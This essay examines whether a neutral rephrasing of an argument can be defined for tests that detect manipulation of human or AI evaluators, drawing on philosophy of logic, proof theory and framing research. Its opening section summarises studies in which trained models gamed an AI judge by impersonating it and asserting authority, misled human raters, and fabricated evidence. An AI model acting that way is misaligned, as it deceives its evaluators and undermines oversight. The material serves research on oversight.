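# The Difficulty of Specifying a Neutral Rephrasing of an Argument

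## Why a test for manipulation needs a neutral rephrasing

A neutral rephrasing of an argument restates its claims without adding anything that helps, hinders or pushes whoever judges it. The idea comes up in attempts to detect manipulation. If an argument persuades people in one wording but not in another, the first wording may have persuaded them, rather than the reasons. That inference is only as reliable as the second wording is neutral, and it is hard to say what neutrality requires.

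The test matters most when someone has to judge an argument whose conclusion nobody can check independently. A reader who has only the text needs to care more about how the author wrote it than one who can run the program or redo the sum, especially if the author is a capable AI model whose training rewarded it for winning approval.

AI safety research produces many arguments of this kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a plan in which AI agents do much of the research that decides whether the next AI model is safe to deploy. Some of that work has no clear criteria of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. An example is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a different, more capable one. In physics, later experiments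 tend to expose errors of judgement, as when physicists gave up the light-carrying aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. But a wrong verdict on a model's safety could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

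An experiment with AI judges supports a version of this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how many of eight votes by a weaker judge model accepted its answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's approval serves as the reward.) The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training and used them to see whether approval and accuracy diverged. After an initial improvement, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had started using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The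 paper's main result is that adding an opponent that criticised each answer held off most of the damage. Kenton and colleagues warn, however, that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive nonsense from sound reasoning in subjects that, unlike mathematics, lack right answers.

Human evaluators are vulnerable too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human approval can teach a model to persuade people when it is wrong. People also don't reliably learn to discount a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI model instructed to argue for a given answer. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without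 that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The models were following instructions and had no special training in winning approval, so the study shows a weakness in the evaluators but not how far training would exploit it.

Manipulation is hard to detect from persuasiveness alone, because good reasons also persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for raising a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Fabricated claims rose more than fourfold. But appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in belief, as were fabrication and browbeating. The size of the shift in an evaluator's belief therefore reveals little about how a text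 produced it, which is what a test for manipulation has to determine.

### The test as an argument

A rephrasing test restates or reorders a text, gives both versions to an evaluator, and treats a changed verdict as a warning sign. The evaluator is the person or AI model that reads the argument, and its verdict can be acceptance or rejection, a score, or a preference. The *content* of an argument is its premises, its conclusion, and the support the author claims the premises give the conclusion. *Presentation* is everything about the text that can change without changing the content, such as wording, emphasis, order, length and layout. *Manipulation* is influence on a verdict by means other than the evaluator's understanding of the reasons given.

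With those terms the reasoning behind the test is short:

1. The two texts have the same content.
2. A sound verdict depends on content alone.
3. The verdict changed from one text to the other.
4. So the verdict depended on something it should not have.

This test is attractive because the tester only has to compare two verdicts, without knowing whether the argument's conclusion is true. The LessWrong post *truthseeking processes tend to be frame invariant* argues informally that what is true about something generally doesn't depend on the frame in which one considers it, so a process good at finding truth should behave the same way whichever frame it starts from. The AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda relies on a similar idea in discussing scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully judge. Oversight schemes depend on small changes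 in the input not producing drastically different outputs. The agenda lists experiments on this with human subjects, and AISI knows of no earlier work on the question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) already gives some cause for concern about AI judges, reporting that they can answer yes both to a question and to its negation.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, so the one used above needs some defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, and describes three families of account, on which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks its target, or puts the target under pressure. The definition above is a bypassing account. A standard objection to such accounts is that a lot of non-rational influence, such as dressing up for an interview, seems innocent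 and isn't usually called manipulation. That objection is mainly about blame, but someone deciding whether to rely on a verdict has reason to care about such influences even if nobody did anything wrong.

A more serious problem is that the definition leaves out plain lies, which trickery accounts would include. A false premise influences the evaluator through their understanding of the reasons given, and any restatement that keeps the content will repeat it. The prosecutor models of Wei and colleagues could invent evidence in every round and still pass a rephrasing test. So the test can detect, at best, only the kind of bad influence that comes from how an argument is presented.

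### A medical example

The four-step argument is valid. If the verdict changed, anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that the content stayed the same or that a sound verdict depends only on content. Each of these premises can be false, as a small example shows.

The figures come from breast cancer screening, as Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues presented them in Scientific American Mind (2009). Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease, and a test finds 9 of them. The test also flags about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are correct, so a person with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having the disease. The same calculation in percentages uses Bayes' theorem, with 1% of people ill, 90% of the ill testing positive and 9% of the healthy testing positive:

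$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 0.09$$

Gigerenzer and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors could work out this probability. Adding a decision turns it into an argument: since the chance of disease is only about 9%, a positive result does not by itself justify surgery. (This takes for granted that 9% is too low a chance to operate on, which most readers will supply without noticing.)

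Suppose that a rewriter drops the words "by itself", so that the new conclusion is that a positive result does not justify surgery. Readers could easily take this as the stronger claim that surgery would be wrong even if a biopsy later confirmed the disease. An evaluator who accepts the original and rejects the restatement may therefore have made no mistake. Or suppose that "finds 90% of cases" becomes "is 90% accurate". The new phrase sounds like a summary, but it no longer specifies what share of sick people the medical test detects, and many readers will think it means that a positive result is right nine times in ten. In both cases the verdict changes because the content changed, so the first premise of the test for manipulation is false.

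The second premise fails in a different way. Consider an evaluator who reads the argument in percentages, sees that the test finds 90% of cases, and assumes that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. The figure of 9% looks like a mistake, so the evaluator rejects the argument. The same evaluator then reads it in counts of people, sees 9 true positives among 98 positive results, and accepts it. Suppose for now that the two texts have the same content. The verdict still changed, but nothing improper happened on the second reading. The evaluator's *comprehension* improved, meaning their correct grasp of what the argument claims and how its premises bear on its conclusion. The case is realistic, since doctors do better on this problem with counts.

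So a sound verdict depends on the content as the evaluator understands it, and presentation affects understanding. It would depend on "content alone" if the evaluator understood every version perfectly, but such evaluators are rare. A rewriter who buries the figures in subordinate clauses can also make a reader reject a good argument, and a tester who trusted the four steps might then suspect the original of manipulation when the fault was in the rewrite.

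In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score the answers of other AI models, often for use in training. They hold that a reward model should give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, but acknowledge that exact equivalence is hard to maintain. For example, putting an answer inside quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but could fairly lower its score for style. They therefore alter two competing answers in the same way and check only whether the better one still scores higher. This is sensible for quotation marks, which should affect both answers about equally, but it helps less with a single argument that has no competitor, or with a paraphrase that happens to clarify one answer and muddle the other.

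There may be no completely unslanted version of an argument to serve as the test's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of surgical risk suggests why. Some evidence indicates that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". These descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. They may still not be *information equivalent*, because a patient might reasonably infer something from the surgeon's choice between them. Yet the surgeon has to choose one, or give both and put one first. Similarly, a rephrasing test can only compare one presentation of an argument with another.

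### Four versions of one argument

A neutral rephrasing, then, has to do two things. It must keep the content, and it must give the evaluator no new help, hindrance or push. Here is the medical argument in percentages:

> One per cent of people have the disease. The test finds 90% of cases and also flags 9% of people without it. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease, so a positive result does not by itself justify surgery.

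In counts of people:

> Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease. The test finds 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 who do not have the disease. Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 have it. So a positive result does not by itself justify surgery.

With one phrase stressed:

> One per cent of people have the disease. The test **finds 90% of cases**. It also flags 9% of people who do not have the disease. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance of having it. So a positive result does not by itself justify surgery.

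And with the conclusion first:

> A positive result does not by itself justify surgery. One per cent of people have the disease. The test finds 90% of cases but also flags 9% of people without it, so a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease.

It is unclear whether any of the other versions is a neutral rephrasing of the percentage version. The stressed version has the same words in the same order, but its bold type draws attention to the one figure that makes surgery look reasonable, and a reader could take this as a hint that the figure should settle the matter. The conclusion-first version keeps all five sentences and loses only the word "So". Its reader knows from the start what the figures are for, which might make the reasoning easier to follow or might make the reader less inclined to question it. The count version changes nearly every number and includes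 a total, 98, that the percentage version leaves the reader to work out. If that total is part of the content, the two versions do not state quite the same argument. If it is only a clearer way to state the same premises, the count version helps the reader, which the definition of a neutral rephrasing also rules out.

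## When two texts state the same argument

Does the count version of the medical argument have the same content as the percentage version? The answer depends on the standard of sameness, and philosophers, logicians and linguists have proposed several. From loosest to strictest, two texts might state the same argument when they have:

1. the same conclusion
2. logically equivalent premises and conclusions
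3. premises and conclusions that express the same thoughts
4. the same thoughts, with the same inferential steps between them
5. the same words

A rephrasing test needs a standard that rules out every change of content and still leaves the rewriter something to change.

### Same conclusion, equivalent premises

People often count arguments by their conclusions. Someone might say "the argument of the passage is that John can't pay his mortgage" and then list two unrelated reasons for thinking so. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* (1998), a conference paper, cites a logic textbook in which Irving Copi counts this way, however many independent reasons support a conclusion. The paper's counterexample is a pair of proofs that God exists, Anselm's ontological argument and Aquinas's Third Way. They share a conclusion, but one could be excellent and the other hopeless, so a single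 grade wouldn't fit both. If a tester swapped one proof for the other and the verdict changed, the tester would learn only that the evaluator preferred one of them.

An obvious repair is to require logically equivalent premises as well. But this would count far too many arguments as the same, because all true mathematical statements are logically equivalent, since none of them could be false. Simard Smith, Moldovan and Goddu (2011), in *Arguments as abstract objects*, discuss two short texts by the philosopher Mark Vorobej. In the first, 25 is not prime because 5 is a square root of 25, and in the second, 25 is not prime because it is the square of 5. Vorobej thinks these could express the same argument, which seems right. But if logical equivalence were enough, "two plus two is four, therefore 25 is not prime" would be the same argument too.

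The standard also fails to tell a good argument from a circular one. If the premises $P$ guarantee the conclusion $C$, then adding $C$ to the premises changes nothing about when they are true:

$$\text{if } P \text{ entails } C, \text{ then } P \text{ is logically equivalent to } P \land C$$

So every deductively valid argument has premises equivalent to a set that already includes its conclusion. The same can be true of an intermediate conclusion. In the medical example, the 9% chance of disease follows arithmetically from the three percentages, so a rewriter could list it as another premise and keep the premises logically equivalent. But the reader would no longer know that the 9% follows from the other figures.

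### The same thought

The German logician Gottlob Frege had a finer standard, which distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, from what he called the sentence's *colouring*. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, goes through Frege's examples. "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although "cur" also conveys something unflattering about the dog. Putting "it is true that" in front of a sentence or changing the sentence from active to passive does not change the thought either. Someone who writes "but" where "and" would do hints, without asserting it, that what follows is not what one might expect.

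A neutral rephrasing has to keep an argument's content and avoid adding slant, and Frege's distinction separates these two tasks. Take the argument "this dog howled the whole night, so its owner should keep it indoors". Replacing "dog" with "cur" keeps the content, if content consists of thoughts, but it also inclines the reader against the dog. Similarly, a rewriter could change "and also" to "but also" in "finds 90% of cases and also flags 9% of people without it". Frege would find the same thought in both versions, though "but" suggests that the false alarms are a problem.

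It is much harder to say when two sentences express the same thought. Sander notes that scholars disagree about whether Frege's criterion was logical equivalence or some kind of cognitive equivalence. If it was logical equivalence, "two plus two is four" and "25 is the square of 5" express the same thought, and the standard is no better than the last one. Cognitive equivalence is stricter. On one common account, two sentences express different thoughts if someone could understand both and still believe one while doubting the other. By this test, even replacing "dog" with "cur" may change the thought, since Sander finds it plausible that a person can have a belief about dogs without having one about curs.

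The criterion of cognitive equivalence causes a special problem for a rephrasing test. Suppose an evaluator understands both versions of a premise, believes one, doubts the other, and changes their verdict as a result. By this criterion, the versions express different thoughts, so the content has changed and the test's first premise is false in exactly the cases the test should detect. A defender could say that only rational differences in belief count, so an evaluator swayed by the sneer in "cur" doesn't show that the thought changed. But then the tester has to know whether the change of mind was rational, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

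### The same steps

Two people can start from the same premise, reach the same conclusion and still reason differently. One might think that 25 is not prime because 5 divides it, another because no square number is prime. Vorobej therefore requires that both use the same inference. Simard Smith and colleagues refine this requirement, counting two arguments as identical if they contain the same propositions, the intended type of inference is the same, and the inferences connect the same propositions. The type of inference depends on how the author means the conclusion to follow, so even an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow has an identity. Anselm would have given a different argument if he had offered his premises only as inductive evidence for God's existence.

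These conditions explain why deleting the word "so" need not change an argument. Goddu, whom Simard Smith and colleagues quote, points out that the support relation can exist without a word to mark it. But a tester usually has only the text, and a text that lacks "so" may leave the intended inference unclear. The conditions also rest on the idea of "the same inference", which nobody has defined. Simard Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they have to leave it to intuition. They ask whether a classical logician and an intuitionist, who rejects some of the classical rules, make the same inference when both conclude "A" from "A and B".

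It isn't even clear how many inferences a text contains. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* concludes that, strictly speaking, each inference is a separate argument. The percentage version of the medical argument then contains two arguments, one from the figures to the 9% chance and one from the 9% chance to the claim about surgery. Monroe Beardsley, another textbook author the paper discusses, would count one argument, because the inferences form a connected structure. A reader who treats the total of 98 in the count version as a separate step will find three inferences there. The paper allows looser ways of counting, since it would be pedantic to describe a long logical proof as twenty or thirty arguments. The count can matter more in a rephrasing test, because an evaluator might accept the arithmetic but reject the step to surgery, and a single verdict of "reject" wouldn't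 show which step the new wording affected.

The same-steps standard may exclude the count version for spelling out a sum, but it allows "cur" because its three conditions don't cover tone. They don't cover emphasis or sentence order either.

The remaining option is to say that two texts state the same argument only if they use the same words. This is too strict for most purposes. Anselm wrote in Latin, so no English version of his text would state the same argument. The criterion also fails to exclude every push, since the version of the medical argument with one phrase in bold would still pass. To exclude that version, a tester would have to hold the typography fixed too, and would then be comparing a text with a copy of itself.

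### What logicians have found out about proofs

Formal logic is a good place to look for a middle standard, if one exists, because a formal proof makes every premise and step explicit. Logicians have faced the same choice between a loose standard and a strict one. According to *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, the question of when two proofs are the same once seemed silly because it appeared to have only two answers, both trivial. Two proofs could count as the same whenever they prove the same formula, or only when they are the same string of symbols.

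In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed something in between, now known as the normalisation thesis. It concerns *derivations*, which are proofs written out in a formal system. Some derivations contain detours. Suppose that one establishes $A$ ("5 times 5 is 25") and $B$ ("25 is odd"), joins them into "$A$ and $B$", and then extracts $A$ again in order to conclude $C$ ("25 is not prime"). Joining the two statements achieved nothing, so a logician can cut it out:

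$$\frac{\dfrac{\dfrac{A \qquad B}{A \land B}}{A}}{C} \qquad \text{reduces to} \qquad \frac{A}{C}$$

The reduction removes the detour along with $B$ and whatever supported $B$. A derivation with no detours is in *normal form*. According to the thesis, two derivations represent the same proof if and only if they reduce to the same normal form. De Castro Alves (2019), in *Synonymy and Identity of Proofs*, compares this to arithmetic, where "3+2" and "4+1" both reduce to "5", which suggests that they stand for the same number.

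This is an attractive model for a neutral rephrasing because a rewriter could change a text a good deal and a machine could check that the argument was still the same. It is less clear whether the model is correct. Došen, in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, compares the thesis to Church's thesis, which identifies the informal idea of a computable function with a precise mathematical one. Nobody can formally prove such a claim, because one side of it is an intuition. Došen does see some support in the fact that mathematicians arrived at matching notions of equality in other fields for reasons unrelated to proofs.

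The most important objection comes from the logician Solomon Feferman, who pointed out in 1975 that a reduction can lose information. Suppose a derivation proves that something holds for every number and then applies the result to one number. Its normal form may prove only the single case. Feferman held that a reader generally learns more from the longer derivation, so the two should count as different proofs. The medical argument could have two versions like this. One writer might show how the chance of disease depends on how common the disease is, for any test, and then put in the figures for this test. Another might only do the calculation with those figures. A reader of the general version can work out what would happen if 10% of people had the disease, and might trust the conclusion more as a result.

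Prawitz replied that he thinks of a proof as the result of applying certain operations to obtain a certain end result. On that view, a reduction that discards the general statement loses nothing that matters. De Castro Alves objects that detours are superfluous only if the whole purpose of a proof is to get from the assumptions to the conclusion, and people also read proofs to learn things along the way. Both positions seem reasonable for different readers. Someone who only needs to know that the conclusion follows can ignore Feferman's extra information, but someone who has to decide how far to rely on the conclusion probably shouldn't.

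The thesis also ignores length. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* points out that reducing a proof to normal form can make it hyper-exponentially longer, so the thesis can count a proof that takes a minute to read as the same as one that nobody could finish reading. That may be fine for the theory of proofs, but the longer proof would be a terrible rephrasing of the shorter one. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) proposes a different standard, which ignores the order in which independent parts of a proof appear but can still treat two derivations with the same normal form as different.

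Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tested such standards in practice by treating the question as one of degree. He defined 19 measures of the difference between proofs and first applied them to five proofs that there are infinitely many primes, written in a small formal system he devised. One was Euclid's proof, and another was the same proof reorganised to state its main idea first as a lemma. These two had the same normal form, as the thesis would suggest. A measure that counted edits to the unreduced proofs did much worse. On that measure, the reorganised proof and Hillel Furstenberg's topological proof were equally similar to Euclid's, each scoring 0.51 out of 1.

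Normal forms were not as successful in Lean, a widely used language in which a computer checks every step. Nikolaou wrote 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, including one pair for each theorem that he regarded as the same argument written differently. None of these pairs had the same normal form, because Lean's automated tools expanded the different wordings into different structures. The labels "same" and "different" were his own, and he suggests collecting mathematicians' ratings next. But those ratings are unlikely to support the normal-form standard, since a proof and its reorganisation into lemmas are a very clear case of the same argument.

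Spelling out a step also caused trouble. When Nikolaou expanded one step of Euclid's proof into three in the small system, its similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.78 when he compared normal forms, and to 0.43 on a measure of how the conclusion connects to the lemmas. He calls this granularity problem the hard one. The total of 98 in the medical argument is a small everyday example of it.

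His results also show that two sensible standards can disagree about which proofs are most alike. Given a supposedly complete list of primes, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof produces a prime missing from it, in this case 211. Furstenberg's proof looks nothing like Euclid's, but it produces the same prime on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried, if one fills in a non-constructive step in the most natural way. Goldbach's proof resembles Euclid's more closely but gives 17 for the list above. So Euclid's proof is closest to Furstenberg's in what it computes, and to Goldbach's in the concepts it uses. Lean's own rule treats any two proofs of the same theorem as identical. Nikolaou concludes that each family of measures defines an "inessential difference" differently, and recommends reporting several measures instead of a single number.

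### Why numbered premises are not a neutral baseline

Ordinary arguments are less explicit than formal proofs, but perhaps a tester could make them explicit by turning each text into a numbered list of premises and a conclusion. If the lists match, the texts state the same argument.

The trouble is that somebody has to write the lists. The medical argument leaves unstated what connects the 9% chance of disease to its conclusion about surgery. At least three premises could fill the gap:

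- Surgery is never justified when the chance of disease is below 10%.
- At a 9% chance of disease, this operation would do more harm than good on average.
- Doctors should not operate while a safer test could still settle the matter.

Each premise gives a different argument. An evaluator might reject the first as arbitrary, want figures for the second, and accept the third at once. The original text doesn't show which one its author meant, and the author may not have had any of them clearly in mind. Leaving the premise out of the list is no better, because the conclusion then doesn't follow. An evaluator who reads the list literally may reject an argument that they would have accepted as prose.

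In *Reconstructing Arguments* (2014), the philosopher Georg Brun describes reconstruction as several connected tasks, including extracting the argument from the text, breaking it into parts and putting it into a standard form. The goals guiding these tasks partly conflict, and work on one task can force the interpreter to revise the results of another. Two careful people could therefore reconstruct the same text's argument differently. One might stay close to the author's words, while the other might add whatever makes the argument strongest.

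Translating the list into logical symbols requires further choices. Michels (2020), in *The Formalization of Arguments*, lists four: what kind of support the premises are meant to give, which formal language to use, what makes a translation into it adequate, and which formal methods to apply afterwards. All four come up only after someone has identified the premises and the conclusion. Even a small change in wording can be disputed. Michels gives the example of inferring "some cat is seen by some dog" from "some dog sees some cat". Some philosophers treat this as a real inference, which relies on the meaning of "sees" and "is seen by", while others hold that the two are the same sentence in different forms. A rewriter who changes the active voice to the passive has therefore replaced a premise with something that follows from it, on the first view, or left the argument unchanged, on the second.

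A numbered list is also a way of presenting an argument. It shows the reader which sentences are premises and which is the conclusion, which the original text may not have done. So reconstructing an argument as a list can be a good way to find out what the argument is, but it adds another version to the comparison rather than a fixed standard for judging the others.

### The loose-or-strict dilemma

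The difficulty common to all these standards can be put as an argument:

1. A rephrasing test needs a standard for when two texts have the same content.
2. A loose standard admits restatements that differ in ways to which a sound evaluator may respond.
3. A standard strict enough to exclude all such differences admits only copies.
4. Every standard is either loose or strict in these senses.
5. So either a changed verdict is no sign of a fault, or the tester has nothing to compare.

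The first premise is hard to deny, since the test starts from the claim that the two texts have the same content. If the tester doesn't state a standard for sameness, whoever rewrites the text will still apply one. Every standard short of identical wording supports the second premise, because each allows differences that a sound evaluator may respond to. Texts with the same conclusion may give different reasons for it. If two texts are logically equivalent, one may still leave out an inference or argue in a circle. If they share a normal form, one may still contain a general result that reduction removes. Even when the thoughts and the steps are the same, an evaluator may find one text easier to read, or reasonably take a "but" as a hint.

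For the third premise, the strict side has to hold emphasis and layout fixed as well as wording, because identical words with different emphasis are not quite a copy. If an evaluator gives different verdicts on two exact copies, the comparison can still show that the evaluator is inconsistent, but the wording can't be the cause.

The dilemma depends most on its fourth premise. The support for that premise is that the obvious candidates fail, which is evidence but not proof that nothing lies between them. The candidates also failed for different readers with different purposes. If the only question is whether 25 is prime, and the evaluator knows what a square root is, it is hard to think of a reason why changing "5 is a square root of 25" to "25 is the square of 5" should affect a sound verdict, even though the restatement isn't a copy. So the dilemma is a strong objection to a standard meant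 to work for every argument and every evaluator, but a much weaker objection to one that a tester adopts for a particular question.

### Can approximate sameness be enough?

One response is that exact sameness of meaning was never a respectable idea. W. V. Quine argued for something close to this in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He considered a test on which two phrases are synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a truth into a falsehood. In a simple language without words like "necessarily", "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass this test if every creature with one organ also has the other, even though the phrases differ in meaning. They would fail if the language included "necessarily". But Quine thought that such necessity made sense only if one already understood truth in virtue of meaning, and that attempts to explain truth in virtue of meaning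 led back to synonymy.

If Quine is right, the tester's first premise has no clear content, a better definition won't help, and the tester can only give up the test. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people largely agree about which expressions mean the same, including ones they have not met before, so they must be drawing some real distinction even if nobody can define it without circularity. This reply seems fair, but agreement on clear cases is little help with the hard ones, where careful readers disagree about whether a rewrite changed the argument.

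Nelson Goodman argues in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two words have exactly the same meaning. "Centaur" and "unicorn" apply to exactly the same things, because neither applies to anything, yet a picture of a centaur is not a picture of a unicorn. Goodman therefore proposed that two words have the same meaning only if the compounds formed from them, such as "picture of a centaur" and "picture of a unicorn", also apply to the same things. He then argued that any two words will fail this test in some compound. Words can therefore only be more or less alike in meaning, and how much likeness is enough depends on the purpose.

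This fits the evidence about proofs well, since Nikolaou also found several kinds of likeness that don't agree with each other. It also makes the dilemma less alarming, because a restatement no longer has to be perfect. But measuring likeness by degree doesn't establish how much change is acceptable. Dropping "by itself" from the conclusion of the medical argument changes the claim, though it removes only two words. Putting every figure into counts changes most of the text but arguably none of the claims. An automatic similarity score would quantify each change, but someone would still have to decide what the score means for the argument.

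Linguists need a practical definition of paraphrase because they collect and produce paraphrases in large numbers. In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy note that strict logical equivalence would exclude most of what linguists call paraphrase, so they accept approximate equivalence instead. They list 25 operations that produce such "quasi-paraphrases". Some, such as changing from active to passive, are harmless in most arguments. Others are riskier, such as replacing a number with an approximately equal one, a specific word with a more general one, or one modal verb with another. Changing "23 people" to "about 25" may not matter in a news summary, but it would change the conclusion of an argument that depends on whether the number reaches 24.

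In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), Marcel Gohsen and colleagues found that researchers use the word "paraphrase" for 25 tasks and subtasks, with different criteria for success. The mix of tasks also varies a lot between collections of paraphrases. They conclude that results from these collections can be misleading and impossible to compare unless researchers state which criteria apply, which researchers usually don't do.

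This last approach is the one that helps a tester. The tester asks which differences should not affect a sound verdict on this question by this evaluator, and can answer that in advance, whereas the question of whether two texts state the same argument may have no answer. For the question "is the chance of disease about 9%?", the tester might allow a change from percentages to counts but forbid any change to the figures or what they refer to. For the question about surgery, the tester would also have to protect the words "by itself" and decide whether the rewriter may state the missing premise. Someone who disagrees with a choice can then say so before seeing the verdicts.

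The approach has drawbacks. Two testers who choose different lists may get different results from the same argument without either having made a mistake, so their results can't simply be pooled. A tester who wants an argument to pass can also permit only changes too small to affect anyone's judgment. And even when two versions have the same content by the list's standard, one may help the evaluator more than the other.

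## What a speaker's choice of words tells the reader

The choice between a survival rate and a fatality rate can reveal something about the speaker, even though neither phrase is loaded the way "cur" is. A doctor who tells a patient that 15% of people die after a treatment could have said 85% survive, and the patient may reasonably wonder why the doctor didn't.

Psychologists call such alternative descriptions *frames*, and a *framing effect* occurs when people respond differently to them. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made framing famous, saw these effects as failures of rationality because they held that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. A rephrasing test relies on much the same principle.

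Researchers usually took "equivalent" to mean logically equivalent. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that the standard should instead be information equivalence, which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between two frames. On their view, only information-equivalent frames have to lead to the same decision.

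Their 2008 chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, discusses an argument that makes logical equivalence look like enough:

1. If A and B are logically equivalent, whatever follows from one also follows from the other.
2. So a person who knows A can infer exactly as much as a person who knows B.
3. So the two people should make the same decision.

Sher and McKenzie accept that two equivalent statements, A and B, have the same consequences. They object that a listener has to infer A from hearing a trusted speaker say it. "The speaker said A" and "the speaker said B" are different facts, even when A and B are equivalent, and different things may follow from them. In one of their examples, someone could describe the same cup as a quarter full, three-quarters empty, or twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. The last description would make most listeners wonder about the other cup.

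### How much a phrase can reveal

Bayes' theorem shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose that a glass is now filled to the halfway mark and a listener wants to know whether it was full before. Suppose also that speakers call such a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if it was full before and 40% of the time otherwise, and call it "half full" the rest of the time. (These numbers are made up.) If the listener starts out thinking that both histories are equally likely, then

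$$P(\text{full before} \mid \text{"half empty"}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

$$P(\text{full before} \mid \text{"half full"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but a listener who reasons correctly ends up with quite different beliefs about the glass.

The same reasoning works for any pair of phrases. Let $C$ be a background fact, and suppose that speakers choose phrase A with probability $a$ when $C$ is true and $b$ when it is false, and otherwise choose phrase B. Hearing A multiplies the odds of $C$ by $a/b$, and hearing B multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. If $a$ is greater than $b$, A raises the odds and B lowers them. The choice of phrase is evidence about $C$ whenever $C$ affects how often speakers choose each phrase, even if they are inconsistent and don't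 intend to signal anything.

The difference disappears if speakers choose their words without regard to $C$, or if the listener already knows whether $C$ is true. It doesn't matter if $C$ has no bearing on the decision. So the same two phrases can be information equivalent for an expert but not for a beginner, or for one question but not for another. This makes the standard hard to apply. Sher and McKenzie point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that one can usually check logical equivalence by looking at the sentences, but checking information equivalence takes research into how people talk.

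### What speakers and listeners do

In one experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had a die with the colours reversed. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that unlikely outcomes would come up often enough to study. When the result was three black and three white, 83% of participants whose die was mostly white reported the number of black rolls, compared with only 36% of those whose die was mostly black. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. A listener who knew these percentages but not which die the speaker had used should conclude from "black three times out of six" that there was about a 70% chance that the die was mostly white.

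Listeners respond to this habit. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full cup of water and one empty cup, asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started out full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

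*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study by McKenzie and Nelson (2003), which found similar results with written descriptions, including descriptions of medical treatments. Participants were more likely to infer that an old treatment had done worse if they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate. They also drew a stronger inference from "half empty" than from "half full". This makes sense because people usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the more unusual choice.

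But the strength of the signal depends on the speakers. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (2018), Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues put the glass question to 200 people in Japan. For a glass that had been empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% for one that had been full, so most people preferred "half empty" either way. If the glass was equally likely to have started full or empty, hearing "half full" from these speakers would raise the probability that it had been empty to 66%, while "half empty" would raise the probability that it had been full to only 57%.

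A speaker's choice of words can also reveal their attitude. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to read a background text about a research team and then describe the team to a supervisor. In one text, the team consisted of leaders in their fields who took on very difficult projects, and in the other, it was hopelessly incompetent. Although both teams had the same success rate, participants were much more likely to describe the impressive team by its successes and the incompetent one by its failures. A supervisor who gives more money to a team described by its successes may therefore be following a sensible, unspoken recommendation.

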